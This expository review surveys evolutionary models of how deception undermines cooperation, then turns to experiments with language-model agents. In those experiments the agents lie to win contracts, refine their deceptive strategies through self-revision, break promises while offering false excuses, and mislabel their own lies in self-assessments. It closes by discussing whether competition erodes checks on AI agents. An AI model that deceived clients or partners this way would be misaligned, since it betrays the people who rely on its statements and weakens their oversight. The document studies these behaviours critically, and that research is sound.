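More gossip doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone starts out knowing Ann is good, but a fifth of the players always say the opposite of what they believe. Each player then asks one other player about her and adopts the answer. After one round, 80% think she is good. This falls to 68% after the second round and 61% after the third, and keeps falling towards half, because honest players now repeat lies they believe. If the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up, her reputation becomes useless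 in the third round, when more than a third of the players are wrong about her.

The norms also differ in how far a single lie spreads. Under stern-judging, two people who disagree about Ben will also disagree about anyone who has dealt with him, whether that person helped him or refused. Under shunning and simple-standing, they will disagree after only one of those choices. Scoring prevents this spread, but it gives players a bad reputation for punishing a cheat.

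Reputation can fail to protect cooperation even without liars. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues on the "leading eight", the norms that had best supported cooperation in earlier models. These norms can become unstable when people judge others privately from incomplete and mistaken observations. Liars make people disagree more about reputations, and the errors they introduce don't average out.

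### What would keep gossip honest?

Számadó and colleagues leave open the possibility of indirect reciprocity. They argue that selection could favour honesty if speakers and listeners shared interests, if liars faced a suitable penalty, or if listeners could check what they heard. Their model includes none of these conditions, but people in a village or workplace meet repeatedly and have many chances to compare stories. The collapse in the model is therefore most relevant to large groups of strangers.

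An earlier model by Nakamaru and Kawata supports this. Cheats who falsely claimed a good reputation couldn't spread when players interacted often enough to check rumours, but they increased when interactions were few. Checking is limited because others must believe whoever exposes a liar, and the accusation may itself be a lie.

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, worked out when shared interests would make gossip honest. They give the gossiper a stake in each of the other two people, which measures how much the gossiper gains when that person gains 1. The stake is zero for a stranger and negative for a rival. Suppose that the listener will help the person under discussion if the gossiper calls him a cooperator, at a cost of 1 to the listener and a benefit of 3 to the person helped. Calling him a cooperator is then in the gossiper's interest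 if

3 × (stake in the person discussed) > 1 × (stake in the listener)

In this game, a gossiper's incentive to praise or criticise someone is the same whether that person is a cooperator or a cheat. A friend will praise the person either way, and a rival with no stake in the listener will criticise them either way. Even a gossiper who cares only about the listener will call a deserving person a cheat, so that the listener doesn't give anything up to help. No combination of stakes therefore gives a gossiper a reason to be honest about both cooperators and cheats.

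Honesty is easier when the truth benefits everyone. If a joint project needs two partners, a gossiper who wishes them both well will truthfully tell one that the other is a cooperator. The model leaves out one important reason for honesty, the risk of losing a reputation for truthfulness, because its listeners believe everything they hear.

Experiments have often found that gossip helps people cooperate, but Számadó and colleagues point out that the players who gossiped had no incentive to lie. Gossip may also work partly because people know they are being watched. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also describes a 2019 trust experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which much of the benefit came from having an observer present, and what the observer wrote mattered less.

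Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, gave players a reason to lie. In Budapest, 234 students played prisoner's dilemmas in which two cooperators earned 1,500 forints each. After five rounds, they could send one another a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and rate their trust in each person from 0 to 100. Players gained or lost money according to how their average rating compared with that of five rivals. Each point of difference was worth 20 forints in some sessions and 2 in others.

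The students sent more negative gossip about their rivals than about other players. They cooperated 39% of the time before gossip was possible and 52% of the time in the round when it began, but the rate fell to 30% by the last round.

Samu and Takács also tested two possible remedies. In some sessions, players could ask for a second opinion about the same person. In others, they could send gossip back to whoever had gossiped to them, which might create a bond. Players cooperated 42% of the time with neither remedy, 40% when they could return gossip, and only 31% when they could ask for a second opinion.

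Second opinions reduced negative gossip about rivals when the ratings were worth little, but not when they were worth more. Trust was also lower when second opinions were available, with an average rating of 37.5 compared with 47.9 when neither remedy was available. Better information may discourage cooperation if it mainly reveals how many people defect.

Surprisingly, players cooperated more when the ratings were worth more (44% versus 32%), perhaps because a good reputation then earned more money. But each combination of conditions had only two sessions, and players in a session influence one another, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

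### Deceivers whom the punishers miss

Groups can also punish cheats directly. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, studied what deceivers do to this safeguard in a public goods game, a standard model of cooperation in groups. It works as follows:

1. Five agents from a population of 100 play together, and each can pay 1 into a common pot.
2. The pot triples, and all five get an equal share, including those who paid nothing.
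3. Agents tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random.

If all five agents pay 1, each gets 3 back and gains 2. If one of them pays nothing, the pot grows to 12 and everyone gets 2.4. The free rider gains the full 2.4, while the others gain only 1.4. Agents can also stay out of the game and take 0.3.

Plain cooperators pay into the pot and pay a small tax to support enforcement. Three kinds of enforcer also pay into the pot:

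- Peer punishers spend 0.7 on each open defector they punish, who loses 0.7.
- Pool punishers spend 0.7 in advance, as if paying for a police force, whether or not anyone defects. They also fine open defectors 0.7.
- Interrogators spend 0.5 on each cooperator or deceiver they check, and another 0.5 on each deceiver they catch. They catch deceivers half the time and fine them 0.8.

An open defector who meets four peer punishers loses 2.8, far more than the 1 he saved by not contributing. A deceiver loses nothing to them, because they think he contributed. Pretending reduces a deceiver's payoff, and reduces it more when there are more open defectors, because they make people suspicious. In a population with no open defectors or interrogators, the first deceiver loses nothing by pretending.

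Sarkadi and colleagues ran each version of the game 1,000 times. The table shows the average results when agents always copied whoever earned more. Cooperators include the enforcers, and the remaining agents stayed out of the game.

| Who enforces cooperation | Cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Peer and pool punishers, with no deceivers present | 99% | 0% |
| The same punishers, with deceivers present | 20% | 62% |
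| Pool punishers and separate interrogators | 19% | 59% |
| Peer punishers and separate interrogators | 20% | 60% |
| Pool punishers who also interrogate | 13% | 60% |
| Peer punishers who also interrogate | 77% | 16% |

When deceivers entered the second version, 29% of the population became deceivers and 32% became open defectors. As in the two-player model, deceivers displaced the agents who had been keeping open defectors out.

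Separate peer punishers and interrogators fail because they would have to make up about 98% of the population to make free riding unprofitable. Free riding stops being profitable when the expected fine is more than 1. An open defector meets four partners and is fined 0.7 by each peer punisher among them, so at least 1/2.8, or 36%, of the population must be peer punishers. An interrogator takes an average of only 0.4 from a deceiver, so at least 1/1.6, or 62.5%, must be interrogators.

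Nothing keeps peer punishers and interrogators in that balance either, because they earn the same when nobody free-rides, so their shares drift. Open defectors can invade if there are too few peer punishers, and deceivers can invade if there are too few interrogators. Agents who do both jobs count towards both requirements, so a population in which 62.5% do both can keep out both kinds of free rider.

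Combining the jobs doesn't keep pool punishers from dying out. They lose 0.7 in every game even when there is nobody to punish, while a plain cooperator's tax is only about 0.02. Plain cooperators therefore earn more and replace them, and free riders then exploit the plain cooperators. Peer enforcers lose a lot only when there are many people to punish or check. The comparison applies less to real central institutions, which can make everyone contribute to enforcement.

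Combined peer enforcement is also fragile. When agents were slightly less reliable in copying whoever earned more, cooperators made up only 28% of the population and free riders 49%. Plain cooperators are probably the cause here too. According to the model's formulas, 99 combined enforcers each earn about 0.0002 more than a single plain cooperator, but when there are two plain cooperators, each enforcer earns about 0.02 less than they do. Enforcers can therefore reliably eliminate the first plain cooperator only if agents respond to tiny differences in payoff.

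This near tie occurs because Sarkadi and colleagues set both the cost of checking someone and the basic tax rate at 0.5. They found that a higher tax made combined peer enforcers more common. A real group might likewise need to reward people who check others.

Skilled deceivers can defeat even a population made up entirely of combined enforcers. If four partners each fine a deceiver 0.8 when they catch him, they will deter him only if each has more than a 31% chance of catching him. Doubling the fine lowers the necessary chance to 16%. But the model leaves out the main danger of heavy fines, which is that enforcers may punish honest people by mistake. Sarkadi and colleagues mention Othello, who mistook Desdemona's despair at not being believed for a sign of guilt.

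### Fakers among the punishers

Deceivers can also pretend to be enforcers. *Faking Cooperation*, a 2025 master's thesis by Andrango Vallejos at Flacso Ecuador, extends a 2001 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd to include people who fake both cooperation and punishment.

Henrich and Boyd wanted to explain why people punish at all. Punishing cheaters benefits the whole group, but people who leave it to others avoid the burden. The group could punish these shirkers too, but then someone has to punish the people who don't punish shirkers, and so on.

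Henrich and Boyd argued that the temptation to shirk gets smaller at each stage of punishment. If nearly everyone cooperates, there are few cheats to punish, so people gain little by not punishing them. They gain even less by not punishing the few people who fail to punish cheats. A weak tendency to copy the majority can then be enough to maintain punishment at some stage, which supports cooperation.

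In Andrango Vallejos's thesis, fakers appear to cooperate and punish but avoid part of the sacrifice each requires. A faker's payoff depends on how often people make mistakes, how likely the faker is to be caught and how much of that sacrifice pretending avoids. Andrango Vallejos simulates how cooperation and faking change over time as people copy both successful individuals and the majority.

Fake punishers could do more harm than open shirkers, because the group counts on them for protection. In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, open defection is unprofitable if at least 36% of the population are peer punishers. If 60% appear to be peer punishers but half are faking, only 30% are real, so defectors could invade.

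Henrich and Boyd's reasoning also applies to fakers, who save little by not punishing when cheats are rare. They would gain mostly from faking cooperation. If learners copy the majority, this could help or harm fakers, depending on what the learners can see. A learner who sees only a faker's public behaviour may come to cooperate and punish for real.

### Brief invasions and the cost of deceiving

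A group can also try to make deception less rewarding. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) tested how much this matters by simulating 50 agents that played prisoner's dilemmas against random partners. Two cooperators scored 3 each and two defectors scored 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. Each agent remembered the last three moves made against it, but not which partners had made them.

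The populations in the first experiment began with cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat, and defectors could arise by mutation. In each generation, two new agents replaced the two with the lowest scores. Some agents also used one of two tricks on a partner's memory just before they played:

- Confusion replaced the three remembered moves with random ones.
- False reassurance changed every remembered defection into cooperation.

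Using deception lowered a deceiver's payoff in every round, whether or not it worked. Deceivers who used confusion and always defected invaded, but their numbers then declined because open defectors could exploit the same confused victims without that loss. Even so, this small group of deceivers greatly reduced the number of cooperators.

Deceivers who give false reassurance can do lasting damage even if they don't survive for long. After they appeared briefly, defectors dominated for many generations. Cooperators eventually recovered, but then more deceivers appeared and the cycle began again.

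Deceivers' success depended heavily on the cost of the trick. Confusion could not persist at a cost above about 0.2. With false reassurance, the cost made little difference until it reached about 0.9, above which deceivers couldn't establish themselves. When the tricks had no cost, cooperation collapsed after about 2,600 generations with confusion and 500 with false reassurance.

The limit is probably lower for confusion because it can reduce the defector's payoff. A defector earns 5 from a tit-for-tat player who remembers cooperation and 1 from one who remembers defection. Confusion makes the two memories equally likely, so it hurts the defector if the victim was already likely to cooperate. False reassurance can only make that victim more likely to cooperate.

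The agents' poor memory may exaggerate the damage. Because they don't know who cheated them, they can't avoid the cheater and may retaliate against an innocent partner. A group that tracks reputations might recover faster.

Kopp and colleagues suggest raising the cost of deception by penalising it, or by teaching people to recognise common tricks so that deceivers need more elaborate ones. But a small increase in the cost could make deceivers more common, as it did in Szolnoki and Perc's model.

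### How each safeguard can fail

The table includes costly apologies, which protect partners in the models of guilt.

| Safeguard | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation through gossip | Mostly accurate reports and a reason to be honest | Liars lose nothing, and honest people repeat their lies |
| Second opinions | Sources with little reason to lie | Rivals lie anyway, or people learn that many others defect |
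| Peer punishment | Enough real punishers who can see who defects | Deceivers hide their defection or only pretend to punish |
| Central enforcement | A way to make everyone share the cost | Cooperators who don't pay for enforcement replace those who do |
| Peer punishers who also interrogate | A good chance of catching deceivers and a reward for checking | Deceivers become too skilled, or cooperators leave the checking to others |
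| Making deception costly | A cost high enough to stop deceivers from getting started | Even a brief invasion lets open defectors spread |
| Costly apologies | A sacrifice that the victim can verify | Fakers imitate the sacrifice or move on to new partners |

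## Do artificial agents become deceptive under selection?

Researchers bred robots that mislead one another well before today's chatbots existed. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes the method. A simple neural network steers each robot, the networks mutate at random, and the best performers pass theirs on. A few hundred generations are enough for cooperation and even altruism to evolve. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* recounts an experiment in which small colonies of robots had to find food among poison sources that looked the same. Colonies that could signal visually ended up foraging better. But in a 2009 study by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, robots evolved to suppress signals that led rivals to food. *After 150 years of watching*, an essay on the study of animal behaviour, takes such results to mean that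 behaviour can work as deception even in very simple systems.

The robots met all the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Their networks varied, later generations inherited them, and success at foraging determined which ones spread. Newer experiments use agents run by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some papers call the process in these experiments evolution even though it lacks one or more of these conditions.

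Vallinder and Hughes came close to meeting these conditions in 2024 with a donor game, in which agents decide how much to give one another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that the more successful half of the agents survived each of ten generations, and that newcomers wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. All three models date from 2024. Selection may not have caused these changes. If a model tends to write more generous strategies than the advice suggests, generosity will grow even when survival is random. The market study therefore adds a comparison group without selection, which most of the experiments below lack.

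### Bidders that rewrite their own strategy

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract. Each knows its own true costs, skills and timetable. A third agent, the client, picks a winner based only on what the bidders write. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but need 21 days, and a senior one would finish in 10 days but charge $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, yet the client's first instruction is to check whether the bidder explicitly promised to meet them.

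Six models released in 2025 played the bidders: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. An older model, GPT-4o, played both the client and an auditor that compared every statement a bidder made with its true profile.

The agents lied from the start, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions when their instructions said nothing about deception and in 90% to 98% when the instructions allowed it.

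Each agent then revised its strategy. It looked back over a session, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. These are the results for agents that had permission to deceive:

| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Sessions with a lie before | Sessions with a lie after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 12% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 46% | 98% | 96% |
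| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 46% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 42% | 90% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 30% | 94% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 24% | 92% | 94% |

The agents won far more often after the revision. They had already been lying in nearly every session, but the share of turns containing a lie rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The number of false claims per session changed less, and for Qwen it fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The agents may have learned to lie more effectively or just to write better bids, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

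The low starting figures are also hard to interpret. The client has to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do when the bidders debate over several turns. But the "before" figures come from contests where each bidder sends a single message, and there the two rates add up to 16% at most. With Kimi K2, neither bidder won any contests. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the rest. If the client always chose one, two equally good bidders would win 50% each, so part of Qwen's rise to 56% could come from more contests having a winner.

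For a smaller set of 10 scenarios and three models, the researchers compared three kinds of guidance. They let some agents reflect freely, advised others not to lie, since getting caught would ruin their reputation, and encouraged the rest to deceive and to treat ethics as secondary to winning. Kimi won 90% of its contracts when encouraged to deceive, but Gemini won 100% when advised to be honest.

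The agents with the honest advice still lied in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of false claims. The comparison is therefore between different kinds of liars, and it can't show how an honest bidder would fare.

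Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine new scenarios when they used a strategy developed under deceptive guidance. Qwen won 67% with a strategy developed under honest guidance, and unrevised agents won between 11% and 22%. This makes sense when a client judges only what bidders say, because promising whatever the client asks for works in any trade, while an honest bid has to fit the facts of each one.

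After being told that deceptive tactics were authorised, Gemini and Qwen also failed to label about 30% of their lies as deception in self-assessments. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception. In the human theory, self-deception makes lies more convincing, but there is no evidence that it did so here. The agents may just have applied the label more narrowly because the tactics were authorised.

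### Was the lying evolutionarily stable?

*Evolving Deception* describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Testing this would require a population of mostly deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers, and a way for the more successful type to spread.

The experiment has none of these. Each agent revised its instructions only once, because the researchers wanted to isolate the immediate effect of a revision. No agent passed its strategy on to another, and losing agents didn't disappear. The researchers varied the model and the guidance, and each agent changed only its own instructions. This is learning from feedback, and one step of it can't show where repeated competition would lead.

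Lying might well be stable with this client, because a client that accepts every promise gives an honest bidder no advantage. But clients in a real market can change too. When more than 90% of bidders lie, promises are almost no help in predicting who will deliver, and a client would do better to ignore them and ask for samples of earlier work. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers could last as a minority only because deception worked less well as it spread, whereas the client in the bidding experiment keeps accepting promises however many bidders lie.

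### Selfish agents in a band of foragers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, built a simulation with births, deaths and inheritance. Agents run by GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each has one of four moral types, which its children inherit without mutation:

- Universal agents care about everyone.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in the same way.
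- Kin-focused agents care about their family and use everyone else for their own ends.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.

Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows how many runs still had members of each type after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
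|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs, and universal agents survived in 12. In every setting, selfish agents survived in at most a quarter of the runs. When food was scarce, they sometimes attacked each other first, because they expected no help from one another and saw other selfish agents as competitors. When types were hidden, their aggression soon revealed that they were selfish.

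Selfish agents weren't always the least successful type. They did as well as reciprocal agents when food was plentiful, and slightly better than kin-focused agents in two other settings. With four runs per setting, a difference of one run means little. According to one passage in the paper, selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication is costly, but in these runs they survived only one time in four.

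Selfish agents were also handicapped because they don't feed their children. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, so many of these children would die even if nobody punished or avoided their parents. A more realistic cheat would exploit strangers and feed its own children. The kin-focused type comes closer to this, and it survived most often when food was plentiful, in 6 of 8 runs. It again survived most often when Zhou and colleagues repeated that setting with two other models. They attribute its success partly to the help that universal agents gave everyone early on.

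No agent in the simulation had instructions to deceive. When agents' types were hidden, kin-focused agents looked cooperative because they helped their families, until others knew them better. This was the closest the simulation came to a false sign of good character, and these agents survived in two of the four runs. The results are stronger evidence that open selfishness fails than that pretence does.

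### Programs that can read each other

People can't inspect one another's intentions, but computer programs can come close. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play on their behalf, and each program could read its opponent's code before choosing a move. Given a program's code, Kimi K2, the 2025 model the agents ran on, could predict with 80% to 87% accuracy whether the program would always cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

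Each agent received one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten contests of ten rounds and could rewrite their programs between contests. Only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead whoever reads it. Even so, they didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

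Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each type of agent earned against every other type and put these payoffs into the replicator equation, treating the instruction as if it were inherited, although no agents reproduced. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so which one prevailed would depend on the starting mix.

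Another experiment used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over, and both the deceivers and the agents with scruples disappeared, so a preference for deception gave no advantage over self-interest in this game.

Successful deceit may do little to keep the population of deceivers stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Universal defection is stable in most of the models in earlier sections, and a population in which deceivers have driven everyone else out is much like one of universal defectors. Agents also made less use of transparency than they could have. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first contest and later relied more on the opponent's past play.

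### Promises, excuses and shared work

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), agents could send each other messages in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, and had neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. The game reversed 10% of the agents' choices, so a partner couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

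This gave deceivers an excuse. Some defected on purpose and then claimed it was an accident, as the faker does in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model of apology. Most agents in this section misstate facts such as prices, deadlines or plans, and don't feign emotion. The false excuse is closer to faked remorse, because the deceiver wants the victim to forgive a defection that will happen again. But the agents didn't have to show any feeling, and sending messages didn't lower their payoffs.

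Deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke about 1% and benevolent agents none. In the games with messages, the average payoffs per round were:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral earns** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive earns** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent earns** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

With messages, deceivers earned the least against every type, so they die out under the replicator equation from any starting mix. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of samples when the researchers resampled the games to allow for chance. Messages also helped neutral agents explain real accidents, and their chance of returning to cooperation after both players had defected rose from 9% to 22%.

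The benevolent agents were the most likely winners, but a population of them would not be very cooperative. With accidental reversals, two players who always meant to cooperate would earn 2.89 a round, and two who always meant to defect would earn 1.29. Two benevolent agents earned 1.90, because although they didn't lie, they meant to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. Two neutral agents earned more, 2.33. Benevolent agents could still replace them, but by a margin of 0.01, which is far too small to be confident about.

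The result was very different in a game with four players who share a supply of apples. In each round an agent either harvests apples for itself or cleans up waste, which benefits everyone. At least two of the four must clean to keep the waste from building up. Here a single deceiver did extremely well:

| Group | Messages? | Deceiver earns per round | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceiver, three benevolent agents | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
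| One deceiver, three benevolent agents | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| One deceiver, three neutral agents | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| One deceiver, three neutral agents | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Deceivers promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds when messages were possible, compared with about 62% when they weren't, which left more apples for the deceiver. These agents could see that the deceiver wasn't cleaning, but they couldn't keep it away from the apples. If they stopped cleaning in protest, they would ruin their own supply as well.

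Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of a planned betrayal. They found none in the words of the deceivers' private reasoning, but a statistical test on the model's internal activity perfectly separated the promises deceivers meant to break from those they meant to keep. The test may have detected only the word the agent was about to produce, because it measured that activity just as the agent was stating its choice. The comparison also included only 25 rounds, out of 1,261, in which deceivers meant to cooperate.

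### Selection without messages

A study by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied selection to a simulated population, but its members exchanged no messages and so could not lie. Four models released in 2025 or 2026 (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, of which 25 were aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. Each of the 12 members of a population had one of these attitudes and drew its strategies from the matching set. Members with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, with each copy replacing another member, until only one attitude remained.

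If payoffs made no difference, aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies would each take over in a third of runs when they started in equal numbers. With the simplest instructions for writing strategies, aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other models. Cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and instructions, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two.

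Cooperation was less secure when 10% of moves went wrong by accident, and aggression did better in all 12 combinations. In the harshest test, with accidents and eight aggressive agents out of 12 at the start, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs. It would take over in 67% of runs by chance alone, and it did no better than this in nine of the combinations, so selection rarely favoured aggression even in the harshest test.

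When a model criticised and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive takeovers from an even start rose from 2% to 23% for Claude and from 14% to 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 2% to 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Self-criticism can thus make harmful strategies more effective even if nobody asks for more harm, which may be relevant to the bidding experiment.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes a conflicting result from Willis and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of agents and let strategies spread by cultural evolution. In their study, newer models led to worse outcomes for society. Population size or the way strategies spread might explain the difference, but no experiment has tested this.

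### How stable are the agents' own dispositions?

Several of these studies instruct an agent to, for example, "be deceptive" and then treat that instruction as a fixed trait. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, played 10,000 short prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, without messages or selection. The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000.

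Rescaling the payoffs changed every model's behaviour, although it shouldn't matter to a player who cares only about payoffs. In the replicator equation, rescaling changes the speed of evolution but not its course. Grok cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, depending on the scale, while Claude's rate varied by only 8 percentage points. The models also moved in different directions, so their average doesn't describe any of them well.

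The agents' instructions sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at the larger scales too. This may be because the game was framed around a criminal interrogation, where being cooperative might mean helping the police. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

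In their simulation of evolution in a finite population playing the same game, larger payoffs made unconditional defection more successful because individuals responded more strongly to payoff differences. The language models, by contrast, acted less like unconditional defectors on average as payoffs grew. An evolutionary forecast based on payoffs measured at one scale may therefore fail at another, because the agents play differently when the payoffs change.

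### False announcements in a struggle for resources

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied 20 GPT-5-mini agents that build industry, raise armies and share a natural environment that can be depleted. Before each turn, agents could announce whom they planned to attack, if anyone. Agents could lose everything and drop out, but no new agents replaced them or inherited any strategies, so the experiment did not include evolution.

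Agents' announcements didn't match their next action in 44% of cases when the instructions didn't mention lying, and in 65% when the instructions allowed it. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, though some may have been changes of plan. An agent that announces an attack and then sees its target build a larger army has a good reason to call it off.

The effect of permission is better evidence of deliberate deception. Most of the increase came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. At most 2% of all announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack, but this share would also be low if agents seldom promised peace.

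The agents could sometimes see how truthful their neighbours had been. When they could, the overall share of false announcements barely changed, but agents broke fewer promises of peace, and the environment no longer collapsed in any run. More agents also survived, and the environment was healthier, when lying was allowed. False threats may do less harm than attacks, and some may have discouraged rivals, but the experiment doesn't show the cause.

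### Why do the results disagree?

The age of the models explains little of the disagreement. The bidding agents, the foragers and the players with messages all ran on models from 2025, yet deception or selfishness succeeded in some games and failed in others. The incentives differed much more:

| Experiment | Who or what decides success | Can others check claims? | Do partners meet again? | How deceptive or selfish agents fared |
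|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, bidding | A client that reads only promises | No | No | Won more contracts after revision |
| Zhou and colleagues, foraging | Food, help from others and fights | Yes, by watching | Yes | Selfish agents survived in 4 of 20 runs |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, prisoner's dilemma | The opponent's program | Partly, by reading code | Yes | Stable once common |
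| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | The partner | Yes, after each round | Yes | Died out when messages were possible |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, shared apples | The whole group's work | Yes, but nobody can exclude a cheat | Yes | A lone deceiver earned most |
| Bhandary and colleagues, struggle for resources | Attacks and a shared environment | Yes, on the next turn | Yes | No comparison between types |

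The two games by Tirapongprasert and colleagues are the clearest comparison because they used the same model and deceptive instructions. Deceivers lost when victims could stop cooperating with just the deceiver, and won when victims could only withdraw help from everyone. The games also differed in the number of players and in whether messages were private, so the ability to exclude deceivers may not fully explain the results, though this explanation fits the human models of conditional cooperation.

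A deceiver has something to lose only if its victims can both find out and act on what they know. The apple cleaners could see who was harvesting and played 30 rounds with them, but neither detection nor repeated meetings helped the cleaners.

Repeat business or checking could remove a liar's advantage in the bidding game. Suppose a liar wins 56% of first contracts, as Qwen did after its revision, and an honest bidder wins 20%. If every contract is a single deal, the liar gets almost three times as much work. But if satisfied clients come back and cheated ones don't, the honest bidder gets more work overall once each satisfied client returns for an average of more than 1.8 further jobs. Without repeat business, clients would have to catch and reject about 64% of the liars they would otherwise have hired, before signing, to bring the liar's win rate down to 20%. The 20% is invented, but a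 version of the experiment with returning clients or checked references could measure the actual rate.

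## How far do these models apply to AI systems?

Companies don't breed commercial AI systems the way researchers bred foraging robots. They train a model, run many copies of it and compete for customers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that improve its score on some measure. Copying puts the same weights on many machines. Customers' choices determine which models make money, and so which developers can afford to build more. Each process resembles part of natural selection, but none resembles all of it:

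| | Training | Copying | Choice by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inheritance** | Each step keeps nearly all of the earlier weights | Exact | Loose: successful developers reuse data, methods and sometimes weights |
| **Variation** | Calculated, not random | Almost none | A small number of rival models |
| **Selection by payoff** | By score | None | By usefulness, price and reputation |

Genes mutate at random, but the usual method of training AI systems calculates which small change to each weight would raise the score. A false beard, or faked signal of cooperativeness, can therefore develop without a lucky mutation. If convincing remorse raises the score and later conduct doesn't affect it, training will produce the remorse directly. But a developer can make the score depend on later conduct, which victims in the evolutionary models can't do.

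A million copies of one AI model have the same weights, so none can replace the others by deceiving better. The competition is among different models and among their developers, and there are few of either. Chance matters more in such small populations, so the replicator equation is a poor guide to which model will win.

The evolutionary models also rely on victims recognising a cheat when they meet again. A single user may never catch an AI system lying, but all its copies share a reputation. Suppose a system makes a false promise in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and users notice 1 in 100 of these. A user who has ten conversations a day would catch it about once in 270 years. If the system has 10 million conversations a day, its users together would catch it about ten times a day. These numbers are invented, but at rates like these people would need to pool their reports. A developer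 who receives the reports can retrain or withdraw every copy at once, instead of dealing with fakers one at a time as a village must.

### Would competition favour deceptive AI?

The case for applying evolution to AI starts from competition between companies and between armed forces. Those that check every decision an AI agent makes will be slower than their rivals, so they gradually stop checking. Some users tell their agents never to break the law, while others only tell them not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule can do everything the other can and more, so it does better whenever it can break the law unnoticed. Rivals then copy whatever succeeds. This can happen without anyone wanting deceptive AI or any agent intending harm. One careful developer can't prevent it, because less careful ones would take its customers.

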